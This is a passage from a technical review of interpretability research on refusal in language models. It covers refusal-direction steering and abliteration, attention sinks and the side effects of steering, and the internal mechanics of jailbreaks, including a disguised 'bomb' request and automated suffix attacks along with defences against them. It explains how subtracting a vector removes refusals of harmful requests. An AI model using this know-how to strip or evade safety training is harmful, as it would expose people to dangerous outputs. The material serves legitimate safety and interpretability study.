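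Itai and colleagues' experiments also point to made-up answers as a side effect. If refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance share a component, weakening the first will make a model more willing to guess. This could partly explain why erasing the refusal direction lowers TruthfulQA scores. Standard knowledge and mathematics benchmarks would mostly not detect the change, because they seldom include questions a model should decline.

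The losses can be larger in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that erasing a refusal direction typically lowered these models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original level. It also increased harmful compliance in all four models they tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Young (2026) compared five pairs of releases in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that newer models don't uniformly resist such edits better than older ones.

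Itai and colleagues warn that, because of this overlap, an intervention meant to stop a model from declining too many ordinary questions could also make it less safe. In Qwen3-4B, steering with the direction for missing knowledge changed how often the model refused harmful requests.

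## Steering refusal with attention held fixed

A refusal vector can change which tokens an attention head attends to or what the head copies from them. If refusal steering depended on changing where heads attend, the vector might have to draw idle heads away from their attention sinks before it could work. Cheng and colleagues tested the two effects separately in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

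For each model they computed a difference-in-means vector and added it in a middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the reply. Without steering, the models answered at least 99% of harmless requests and at most 4% of harmful ones. Adding the vector cut the share of harmless requests answered to 3% or less, and subtracting it raised the share of harmful requests answered to between 80% and 85%.

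### Tracing a vector through a whole reply

Activation patching usually compares two prompts at a single next token, as in the example of the Louvre and the Colosseum. A steered model gets the same prompt as an unsteered one, and the vector acts on the whole reply. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the steered run with the unsteered one:

1. Generate a reply with steering and one without, and keep the prompts where steering turned refusal into compliance or the reverse.
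2. Feed one of these replies back to the model, once with the vector and once without, so that both runs have the same text behind them at every position.
3. Wherever the two runs prefer different next tokens, measure the gap between the logits of those two tokens.
4. Estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to the gap, and average over all positions and replies.

A connection runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one, for example from a feed-forward block to the values of an attention head. Qwen 3 8B has 195,865 connections from the steered layer onward, too many to patch one at a time, so Cheng and colleagues used an approximation:

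$$\text{importance}(u \to v) \;\approx\; (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \overline{\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}}$$

The first factor is the change steering makes to component $u$'s output. The second is how sensitive the logit gap $m$ is to component $v$'s input, averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and full. The estimate for Gemma used about 40,000 positions.

They then kept only the highest-scoring connections and reset the others to their unsteered values. They needed 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen to recover 85% of the vector's effect on the logit gap. The connections outside these circuits recovered almost nothing on their own. The 85% was measured on logits along a reply that had already been written, so it doesn't mean that the circuit alone would produce 85% of the changed replies.

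### Three vectors, one circuit

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors for the same layer, one to make example replies more likely and the other to make replies with the desired behaviour more likely relative to replies without it. The three vectors in each model pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, yet their circuits were nearly the same. A larger circuit for one vector contained about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another.

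The circuits were also interchangeable, in that a vector kept most of its effect when it could act only through the circuit found for another vector. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. This may help explain why Wollschläger and colleagues found so many directions that control refusal, since later layers can turn quite different vectors into the same behaviour through the same connections.

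The three vectors aren't fully independent, though, because Cheng and colleagues steered the model with the difference-in-means vector to get compliant replies to harmful requests for training. They also studied only refusal. They didn't compare its circuits with that of a vector for another behaviour at the same layer, so it is hard to know how much of the overlap is specific to refusal and how much consists of connections that would carry any steering vector.

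### Freezing the attention weights

In the central test, Cheng and colleagues ran the model twice for every new token. The first run, without the steering vector, recorded every head's attention weights. The second run, with the vector, reused those weights in every layer and generated the next token. Steering could then change what a head copied, but not how much attention it gave to each token.

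The test removes the vector's direct influence on attention, but the vector could still affect attention through the words of the reply. Once the steered model has written "I cannot", the unsteered run also processes those words, and its attention changes accordingly.

They blocked three other paths in the same way or by subtracting the vector from a component's input. The table shows how many percentage points of steering performance each change cost, first for inducing refusal of harmless requests and then for removing refusal of harmful ones:

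| Blocked path | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, frozen | 3 / 6 | 11 / 15 | 5 / 13 | 8.83 |
| Values, frozen | 57 / 74 | 96 / 60 | 47 / 50 | 64.00 |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 35 / 60 | 86 / 38 | 17 / 46 | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 29 / 23 | 50 / 76 | 60 / 33 | 45.17 |

Freezing the attention weights reduced steering's effect on the six rates by an average of 8.83 points, about a tenth of the original 89-point average. With frozen attention, Gemma still refused 97% of harmless requests and answered 74% of harmful ones. Refusal steering therefore works mainly through the output-value circuit, and the query-key circuit contributes little.

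Freezing the values weakened steering far more, because it undoes every change that steering makes to what heads copy, including changes that arrive through earlier layers. Subtracting only the vector from the input to the values had almost three quarters of that effect. Cheng and colleagues point out that this is a larger loss than from subtracting the vector from the feed-forward inputs, but the two averages are less than two points apart, and which path matters more depends on the model and the task. The paths also overlap, since a signal can pass through a head and then a feed-forward block, and blocking either would stop it.

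The connection scores are consistent with the freezing test. Connections leading to queries and keys made up about 44% of the full circuits in Llama and Qwen, but only 7.5% of the most important connections in Llama and 5.8% in Qwen. In Gemma, none of the most important connections led to queries or keys. Steering evidently changes the attention scores of many heads, but each change matters little for refusal.

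Part of the reason may be that adding the same vector to all of a head's keys leaves its attention unchanged. *DISCO* (2025) proves this and proposes steering queries, keys and values directly. Every score for a given query changes by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. This holds only approximately for a vector added to the residual stream, because normalisation scales the vector differently at each token. The vector can also still affect attention through the queries.

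Steering can change attention considerably. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B at every token in layer 10 and found that the instruction's tokens attended to each other much less. A vector can apparently change attention even if its main effect doesn't depend on that change. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) attributes a loss of general ability to such changes when the vector is added to queries, as the next section discusses.

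In the frozen runs, an idle head that sent 90% of its attention to the sink without steering still sent 90% there with steering. Steering worked almost as well as it did when attention could change, so it doesn't need to make idle heads active again.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the "refuse-and-redirect" feature acted mainly through the queries of certain heads. The difference may come from the task. Giving a wrong letter in a multiple-choice test requires a head to attend to one option instead of another, while starting a refusal may only require heads to add a general signal, which they can copy from almost any steered token.

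Some evidence suggests that other kinds of steering also bypass the query-key circuit. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they took a vector normally added just before the last layer and added it only to the queries, keys or values of one head at a time. Adding it to any single head's queries or keys had little effect, while adding it to the values of one particular head accounted for the whole contribution of attention. A vector trained to be added after the attention block worked equally well. This is a weaker test than freezing attention in every layer, because a vector added just before the last layer can redirect attention only in that layer.

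### What the heads write

If steering works through what heads copy, we can calculate what each head does with the vector. Cheng and colleagues call the result a steering value vector:

$$\mathrm{svv}^h = (s \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV}^h$$

Here $s$ is the steering vector, $\gamma$ contains the learned scale factors of RMSNorm, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the output-value circuit of head $h$ written as a single matrix. The result is the same for every prompt, and only how much of it the head adds depends on the text.

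They interpreted these vectors with the logit lens, which estimates the tokens a vector would promote if it went straight to the output step. In Gemma, the vector trained on example replies had seemingly meaningless top tokens, such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After passing through head 1 of layer 16, it promoted "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". That head produced words related to "forbidden" for all three refusal vectors. In Llama, the difference-in-means vector was also unreadable until it passed through individual heads.

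Head 6 of layer 17 in Gemma worked against the steering. When Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to its vector, they found words related to harm only after flipping the vector's sign. Steering seems to make this head subtract a concept that other heads add. The researchers suggest that this happens because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so a push along one direction also affects others.

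The logit lens gives suggestive evidence at best. Cheng and colleagues picked the displayed words by hand from each head's top 20, and they looked at heads they already knew to be important. The method also leaves out what later layers do with a head's output. Half or more of the most important connections lead to feed-forward blocks, which the team did not examine closely.

### Dropping most of the vector

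A steering vector has as many entries as the residual stream, but refusal depends on few of them. Cheng and colleagues measured how sensitive the logit gap was to each entry and set the least important ones to zero. Steering kept most of its effect with about 85% of the entries removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Even removing up to about 40% of the entries at random weakened steering only slightly, so the signal is fairly redundant.

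The most extreme case is Llama's difference-in-means vector. The table compares versions of it on harmless requests and on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that they hadn't used to find the circuits:

| Entries kept | Harmless requests answered, vector added | Harmful requests answered, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 3.0% | 87.2% |
| About 117 | 3.5% | 82.7% |
| 9 | 95.5% | 82.7% |

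Nine entries were enough to remove most refusals but caused almost none, so the claim that Llama needs only nine entries holds only for removing refusals. One possible reason is that a vector with so few entries also has a much smaller norm, and it may take a smaller push to stop this model from refusing than to make it refuse.

The entries that matter in each of the three vectors overlap more than chance would predict, which is consistent with the vectors' shared circuit. Removing the entries that refusal doesn't need made the damage to ordinary text somewhat worse. On a large collection of general text, the full vector raised Gemma's perplexity from 12.8 to 17.6, and a version with 84% of its entries removed raised it to 20.1. The same happened in Llama and Qwen.

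### How a sink could weaken steering

Steering value vectors describe what a head adds, but not how much of it. That amount depends on the sink, because of normalisation.

Sinii and colleagues prove that if we ignore normalisation, the attention pattern makes no difference at all. Adding $s$ at every token adds the same term, $sW_V$, to every value the head reads. Since the attention weights sum to one, the average of this constant is the constant itself:

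$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_j + sW_V) \;=\; \sum_j A_{ij}v_j \;+\; sW_V$$

A head with all its attention on the sink would then pass on the vector as fully as any other head. It would also stop being idle, because the steered sink's value would no longer be close to zero.

RMSNorm changes this, because it rescales whatever steering has added along with the rest of the token's vector. The sink's vector is far longer than the others, so the steering vector shrinks much more there. Cheng and colleagues derive the general case, in which the head's direct contribution from steering at token $i$ is

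$$\alpha\left(\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{\mathrm{rms}(h_j+\alpha s)}\right)\mathrm{svv}^h$$

The term in brackets is the average of the tokens' scaling, weighted by attention. They needed this term only to show that it doesn't affect the logit lens ranking, but it also implies that an attention sink weakens steering.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measured result. Suppose that ordinary tokens have vectors of length 50, the sink has a vector of length 1,000, and the steering vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to both. As a share of the total length after steering, the added vector is

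$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{50^2+10^2}} \approx 0.196 \quad\text{at an ordinary token,}\qquad \frac{10}{\sqrt{1000^2+10^2}} \approx 0.010 \quad\text{at the sink.}$$

A head that reads only ordinary tokens passes on 0.196. If it gives 90% of its attention to the sink, it passes on

$$0.9 \times 0.010 + 0.1 \times 0.196 \approx 0.029$$

which is about a seventh as much. Most of that comes from the 10% of its attention that still goes to ordinary tokens. With a very long sink, the amount that gets through is roughly proportional to the attention that goes elsewhere. This is the implicit gate that Fu and colleagues derived from the softmax formula, so the gate that keeps an idle head's normal output small would also keep out most of the steering vector.

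The gradient bound McClendon and colleagues use supports the argument, because the same matrix of derivatives determines how much a small added vector changes RMSNorm's output. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove the same bound and report stronger damping for longer vectors in models they trained.

Normalisation can also limit steering in practice. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 21% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 36% and 38% for the layers on either side. Placing a vector just after the next layer's input normalisation largely closed the gap. Sinii and colleagues didn't separate the sink from other tokens, so their results aren't specific evidence about sinks.

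All three models that Cheng and colleagues steered seem to meet the conditions for the effect. In Qwen 3 8B, the massive activations that Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced begin well before the steered layer and last almost to the end of the network. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in the other two models when the text began with a start token. Zeroing these activations in Gemma 2 2B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8 to 102.

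The effect's strength depends on the ratio between the length of the start token's vector and the lengths of the other tokens' vectors, which models can reach in different ways. In Gemma 7B, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, all tokens start out with long vectors, and the model shortens the others instead of lengthening the start token's. Gemma 2 also applies a second RMSNorm after each attention block, which could partly undo the weakening if all the heads in a block were affected equally.

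Even if sinks weaken steering, they didn't prevent it in these experiments. The heads that matter for refusal may attend mostly to ordinary tokens, or active heads and feed-forward blocks may make up for the idle heads. A user can also compensate with a stronger vector, but it would affect every other component more strongly too.

One test would be to record the token lengths and attention weights during steering, calculate the bracketed term for each head, and check whether heads with stronger sinks add less of their steering value vector. A more direct test would compare ordinary steering with adding a vector directly to the values, as in *DISCO*. This happens after normalisation, so the sink's length can't shrink the vector. If the two methods were equally strong at ordinary tokens, the second should have a larger effect on the heads with the strongest sinks. If refusal rates stayed the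 same anyway, those heads would probably have little to do with refusal.

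## Steering side effects: displaced attention and outlier channels

Refusal steering still works when researchers freeze every head's attention, but the attention changes that steering normally causes may be harmful. Steered models often get worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, and *Don't Lose Focus* attributes much of this loss to displaced attention. The paper studies steering vectors added to the queries of attention heads instead of to the residual stream. Their effect is easy to calculate because a head uses queries only to score tokens.

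### Why only differences between keys matter

Suppose we add a vector $\lambda r$ to the current token's query. The score of token $j$, whose key is $k_j$, changes by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key as a list of numbers. Softmax ignores any change that all tokens share, so the only thing that matters for two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$\delta_a - \delta_b = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r\cdot(k_a - k_b)$$

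If $r$ is perpendicular to the difference between the two keys, the ratio of the tokens' weights stays the same however strong the steering is. Otherwise the ratio changes by a factor of $e^{\delta_a-\delta_b}$. For example, suppose a group of tokens gets 80% of a head's attention, four times as much as the rest. If steering lowers the group's scores by 1 relative to the others, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, and the group's share falls to about 60%.

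### How steering drains a head's main tokens

The researchers recorded attention on ordinary mathematics, reasoning, instruction and reading tasks. For each head, they defined the focus set as the smallest set of tokens that received 80% of its attention. The remaining tokens are the tail. Contexts averaged about 250 tokens, and the focus set had fewer than 30.

They then added a vector for power-seeking to the queries in every layer. The focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of the pairs of a head and a generated token, and at least 25 points in 10% of them. Stronger steering moved more attention to the tail.

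Steering reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 school mathematics problems from 75% to 53%. In 11% of its replies, the steered model wrongly claimed that it lacked information, which the unsteered model never did. For example, one problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15 and asked for the total with a tip. The steered model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided.

Here the model abstained even though it had the information, and nobody was steering it to decline. Something similar happens in Gemma 2, where an unknown-name feature lowers attention to a name that later heads would otherwise read. But the researchers didn't report how much attention to the price itself fell.

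### Removing only part of the vector

Making $r$ perpendicular to every difference between keys would fix this but cancel the steering completely, because a vector added to the queries can affect the output only through those differences. A milder version removes only the directions in which keys vary most. When this was tested, removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variance in keys eliminated most of the steering.

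Their alternative, key-orthogonal projection, protects only the balance between the focus set and the tail:

1. For each head, collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens, using 4,000 example prompts.
2. Find the directions that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences, and remove them from the steering vector.
3. Use the projected vector only in the 20% of heads where the original overlaps most with those differences, and the original vector in the rest.

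Steering can still move attention among focus tokens or among tail tokens. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column averages scores on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | Truthfulness score | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Vector added to queries | 2.55 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
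| Projected vector added to queries | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Vector added to the residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20.3 |

The paper reports that projection reduces the loss of ability by a factor of 5 to 7 and keeps over 95% of the steering effect. Averaging its detailed scores gives a factor of about 8 for Llama and 4.6 for Gemma 2 9B.

Projection also shortens the vector, so the improvement could have come from weaker steering alone. To check, the researchers shortened the original vector by the same amount in the same heads without changing its direction. Truthfulness was almost the same as with projection, but average accuracy on two ability tests was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% with projection and 72.9% without steering.

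They also steered only the selected heads, using each part of the vector separately. The part that projection keeps raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered ability by 6.0. The part it removes raised truthfulness by 1.7 points and lowered ability by 18.4. Most of the damage therefore comes from directions that add little truthfulness.

### Whether the lost attention was doing any work

The focus set is defined by attention alone, with no exception for the first token, so it includes the sink in any head with a strong attention sink. Nearly half the heads in Llama 3.1 8B pass Barbero and colleagues' 80% threshold for a sink. In these heads, the first token may often be the entire focus set, with every word of the question in the tail.

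For those heads, "losing focus" would mean that steering has made an idle head active. Suppose a head gives 85% of its attention to a sink with a near-zero value and 15% to ordinary tokens. If steering moves 15 points from the sink to the ordinary tokens, the head's output roughly doubles. The head now adds more noise to the residual stream, though it hasn't lost any information. This noise could harm arithmetic, just as missing a number could.

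Sinks may matter here. In Gemma 2 9B, two directions per head accounted for half the squared size of the key differences. Removing only those two raised average ability under power-seeking steering from 12.6 to 43.6, compared with 57.0 without steering. A sink's key is nearly the same in every prompt, so subtracting ordinary keys from it would produce a large constant direction like these. Other fixed tokens, such as the markers around a user's turn, could also produce one.

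The pizza example favours the other explanation, that heads stopped reading something they needed. So does a test in which Llama had to retrieve a value hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. Steering the queries lowered accuracy from 98% to 73%, and projection raised it to 88%. Both kinds of damage may well occur, in different heads. Repeating the measurement with the first token left out of both sets would show how much of the lost attention came from the sink.

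The measure can also miss harmful shifts. If attention moves from the pizza's price to the sink, and both are in the focus set, the measured loss is zero.

### Why this doesn't contradict the frozen-attention result

In *Don't Lose Focus*, steering fails without changes in attention, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering hardly needs them. The results differ because *Don't Lose Focus* steers through the queries, which affect the output only through attention, while Cheng and colleagues added their vector to the residual stream, where it also reaches the values and the feed-forward blocks. The dependence on attention in *Don't Lose Focus* therefore doesn't show how models normally implement refusal.

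Both results could hold for the same residual-stream vector, which could cause refusal through the attention values while damaging arithmetic through the attention scores. In that case, freezing attention during steering should preserve the refusals and restore some of the lost ability. *Don't Lose Focus* leaves residual-stream steering to future work, so its explanation of the damage may not cover the last row of the table.

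### Steering four tokens instead of all of them

Another way to limit the damage is to steer fewer tokens. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* compares vectors added at every token, including those the model generates, with vectors added only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The researchers trained each kind separately to make replies mention a given concept, such as nighttime. They then gave the steered models school mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over 50 concepts:

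| Model | No steering | Every token steered | Four prompt tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

Part of this gap comes from the strength of the steering. At half strength, steering every token left Gemma 2 9B with 75% accuracy and Qwen2.5 32B with 82%, both higher than with four-token steering. But the weaker steering was easy to override. When the prompt told the model to avoid the concept, half-strength steering scored 0.12 in Gemma and 0.15 in Qwen on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.58 and 0.71 for four-token steering. Every-token steering at full strength was the most resistant, scoring 0.79 and 0.91. This trade-off between accuracy and resistance would also matter for refusal, where a user may argue against the steered behaviour, but these experiments didn't test refusal.

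With four-token steering, the vector can influence the reply after its first word only if later tokens attend, directly or indirectly, to the steered ones. In Gemma, one of the four is the start token, the usual sink. Steering the first and last prompt tokens in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.91 for overall quality, while steering the last two scored 0.71. The other two models showed almost no difference. A trained vector may therefore sometimes turn the sink into something like Fesser and colleagues' broadcast sink, from which many tokens copy the same content.

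The researchers also drew attention maps for layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B, just after the steered layer, using the prompt "How can I make a cake?" and steering with a concept about dates and publication details. With four-token steering, the maps looked much like those of the unsteered model. With every-token steering, three of the eight heads almost stopped attending to the words of the question, and most of their attention went to the start token.

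In these maps, steering seems to have made working heads idle, possibly because a strong steering vector makes ordinary tokens harder to tell apart after normalisation. It changes the start token's much longer vector less, so the start token's key could keep its advantage in attracting attention. The maps cover one prompt, one concept and one layer, so they show that steering can push attention into a sink, but not how often it does.

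### One channel with most of the variance

The extreme values associated with sinks can also mislead researchers when they compare steering vectors. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured each residual-stream channel's share of the activation variance. The largest share was 59% in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. It was 70% in gpt-oss-20b, which has a learned sink, so a learned sink doesn't prevent one channel from holding most of the variance.

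Massive activations are nearly constant from text to text, but they can dominate the variance across tokens because only a few tokens have them. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 300 in some channel and the rest have zero. That channel's variance is about 890. If each of 4,095 other channels has a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to about 1,020, and the single channel accounts for 47% of the total.

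Now take two steering vectors with three channels, the first of which is the outlier. One vector is (9, 3, 0) and the other is (9, 0, 3). They share nothing outside the outlier channel, yet their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{9\times 9}{\sqrt{90}\,\sqrt{90}} = 0.90$$

Standardising divides each channel by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 30, 1 and 1, the vectors (9, 3, 0) and (9, 0, 3) become (0.3, 3, 0) and (0.3, 0, 3), and their cosine drops from 0.90 to 0.01. Raw cosines can be just as misleading for real vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the raw directions from two different sets of moral examples also had a cosine of 0.90.

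The usual statistical test doesn't solve the problem. It draws random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the activations, and counts a cosine as high if it exceeds 95% of the cosines between random pairs. In the example, most random vectors point almost entirely along the outlier channel. Two plausible draws are (25, 1, −1) and (40, −1, 1), whose cosine is 0.996. The test would therefore treat the pair with a cosine of 0.90 as unremarkable, even though the two vectors look nearly identical without it. Neither the raw cosine nor the test shows whether the vectors agree in the other channels. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports thresholds of 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, which almost no real result could pass.

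Reblitz-Richardson corrects for this by standardising every channel, using standard deviations measured at the same kind of token with sink tokens excluded, and then recomputing both the directions and the test. OLMo-3, which has no dominant channel, serves as a check, and its results lead to the same conclusions with or without standardising.

Standardising can change the size of a result without overturning it. While gpt-oss-20b was writing out its reasoning, its refusal direction had a raw cosine of 0.57 with a direction for harm and 0.22 with one for moral content unrelated to harm. Standardising lowered these to 0.49 and 0.13, so refusal was still closer to harm, and the ratio between the two cosines increased.

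Standardising is still a choice about how to weight the channels. It gives a channel with small activations the same weight as one with large activations, even though later layers may not use the smaller one. Ablation and steering don't depend on this choice because they measure effects on the model's behaviour, so they give better evidence that two directions share a function.

The problem could also affect attempts to predict when steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences averaged into a vector point in similar directions. In a model with a dominant channel, those differences might align mainly because of that channel.

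### Comparing refusal directions at the end of the prompt

Researchers usually compute refusal directions at the last tokens of the prompt, where the outlier may matter less. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found the outlier at the tokens of the request but not at the token just before the reply.

That position has a different problem, because the activations vary along only a few directions. One estimate of their number is the participation ratio,

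$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Ten directions with equal variance give 10, and one direction with nearly all the variance gives about 1. Just before the reply, the ratio was between about 9 and 15 in all four models, despite thousands of channels. With ten effective dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.3 in magnitude. The thresholds for a high cosine at this position were 0.41 in OLMo-3, 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama.

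Reblitz-Richardson compared each model's refusal direction with its direction for judging an action morally wrong. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen, all below the thresholds, though the Qwen result depends on standardising. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values in OLMo-3 and Llama to mean that these models actively separate the two decisions. That seems too strong, because by a rough calculation, a fifth to a third of random pairs in so few dimensions would be at least as close to perpendicular.

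These thresholds also change how to read the earlier comparisons between kinds of declining. The cosine of 0.19 that Itai and colleagues reported between missing knowledge and harm is well above chance for random directions across all channels. But if Qwen3-4B's activations at the end of the prompt are concentrated in as few channels as those of these four models, 0.19 is unremarkable, and the case for a shared signal in that model depends on the steering results. The 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues reported would still exceed the thresholds, but their models include Qwen2.5 7B, so that comparison is worth repeating with standardised channels.

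## What jailbreaks change inside the model

Steering removes refusal by changing a model's activations directly, while a jailbreak has to do it through text alone. The text might keep the refusal signal from forming, so the model answers, as it does by default. The signal might also form but be outweighed by a stronger signal towards answering. Or the instructions might require a kind of reply that leaves little room for a refusal. Researchers have found signs of all three in different attacks.

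### How Claude 3.5 Haiku builds up a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the attribution graphs they had used for unknown names. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it will write one for either chemical alone. In graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced the model's refusals.

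Some of these features respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, and are active mostly in ordinary text. They help activate general "harmful request" features, which promote a refusal and are active mainly when a user asks a chat assistant for something harmful. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to the general features. If so, a jailbreak could break the connection and leave the knowledge of harm in place.

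### One disguised request that worked and one that failed

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a jailbreak that partly works on Haiku. It disguises the word "bomb" in a request for instructions, so the model has to assemble the word itself. Haiku wrote the word, gave a sentence of general information and only then refused. The graphs suggest this sequence:

1. Separate groups of features each promoted part of the word, and nothing combined the parts before the model wrote them. Until then, the model had no internal representation of a bomb that could lead to a refusal.
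2. Once the word was in the reply, features for bombs were active. But the two most plausible harm-related features reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak on the undisguised request. The attention heads had apparently not joined the subject to the request for instructions.
3. The model then restated the task in its own words. This activated features for making a bomb, at about 80% of their usual level.
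4. The model still finished its sentence. It refused at the start of the next one, where features for a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features.

To test the second step, the researchers set a "make a bomb" feature to ten times its later level as soon as the word appeared. This activated the harmful-request features, and the model could refuse immediately. Boosting features for bombs in general never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. Early in the reply, the model therefore represented the subject but had not yet combined it with the request.

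Attention matters more here than it did in refusal steering. The test above produced a refusal only when the researchers let attention change. In a second test, they suppressed the "new sentence" features. The model still refused with attention frozen, but kept complying when attention could change. Attribution graphs can't explain this difference because they treat attention as fixed.

Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates* describes a failed attempt to disguise the same word more simply. Haiku refused this version even more readily than the undisguised request. The graph showed features for "bomb" feeding the harmful-request features directly, with no sign of features for making one. This suggested that the verb wouldn't matter, so the researchers changed the request to ask how to detect a bomb. The model still refused, and its reply implied that the user wanted to create one. When they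 asked the same harmless question using the successful disguise, the model answered in full.

The graph doesn't show why the simpler disguise triggered a refusal, because much of the input to the harmful-request features came from parts of the computation that the transcoder doesn't capture. Anthropic speculates that this disguise resembles jailbreaks that appeared in the model's training, but found no direct evidence for that. These results are preliminary and cover only two prompts in one model.

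### Attention moves away from the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for a pattern that holds across attacks and models. They measured how much attention each head gives the harmful request just before the reply begins, and divided the share under attack by the share without it:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{attack}}}{p_{\text{plain}}}$$

The experiment used 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that repeatedly adjusts a block of text placed after the request. In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to 0.3 at the end. The added text stayed the same length throughout, so dilution by extra tokens explains only the first drop, from 1 to 0.8. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and with two other families of attack.

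A weakness of the rate is that a head whose share falls from 1% to 0.3% counts as much as one whose share falls from 60% to 18%. Many of the heads may be unrelated to refusal.

Hu and colleagues then built a defence that divides the attention scores of the input tokens by a number below one before the softmax. This increases the differences in attention between those tokens without changing the total attention to the input. They tested it on attacks that had all succeeded against the undefended models. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model on ordinary tasks.

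| Model | Attacks that still succeed | Replies preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% → 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% → 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% → 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% → 84.4% |

This doesn't establish that lost attention causes jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues point out that sharpening could make an attack fail in two ways. It could return attention to the request and so restore the refusal, or it could concentrate attention on the attack text, so that the model misunderstands the request and writes something harmless.

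Because of attention sinks, the defence could also make some heads more idle if it rescales the start token along with the rest of the input. Suppose the request and the attack text are each a single token, and a head gives 80% of its attention to the start token, 15% to the request and 5% to the attack text. Dividing the scores by 0.5 squares the ratios between these shares, so the start token's share rises to 96% and the request's falls to 3%.

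### Where the lost attention goes

Hu and colleagues measured attention to the request but not to sinks, so the lost share could have gone to the attack text, the start token or both. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same kind of automated attack, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, and measured what each part of the prompt contributes. They focused on the template tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. If $y$ is the output of an attention block at the last of these tokens, and $y_T$ is the part of it copied from a group of tokens $T$, the group's dominance is

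$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The groups' scores sum to one. In one example, the request's contribution faded after layer 7 and the attack text dominated after layer 15. Across 30 harmful requests, the attack text contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks.

They also tested whether the attacks depend on this flow of information. In 1,000 successful attacks, they stopped the template tokens from attending to the attack text, and nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the flow from the attack text to other tokens only occasionally made an attack fail. They then took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

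In this type of attack, heads mainly copy content from the attack text instead of the request. Some attention may still move to sinks. A sink with a near-zero value has near-zero dominance however much attention it gets, so measuring dominance would not detect this shift.

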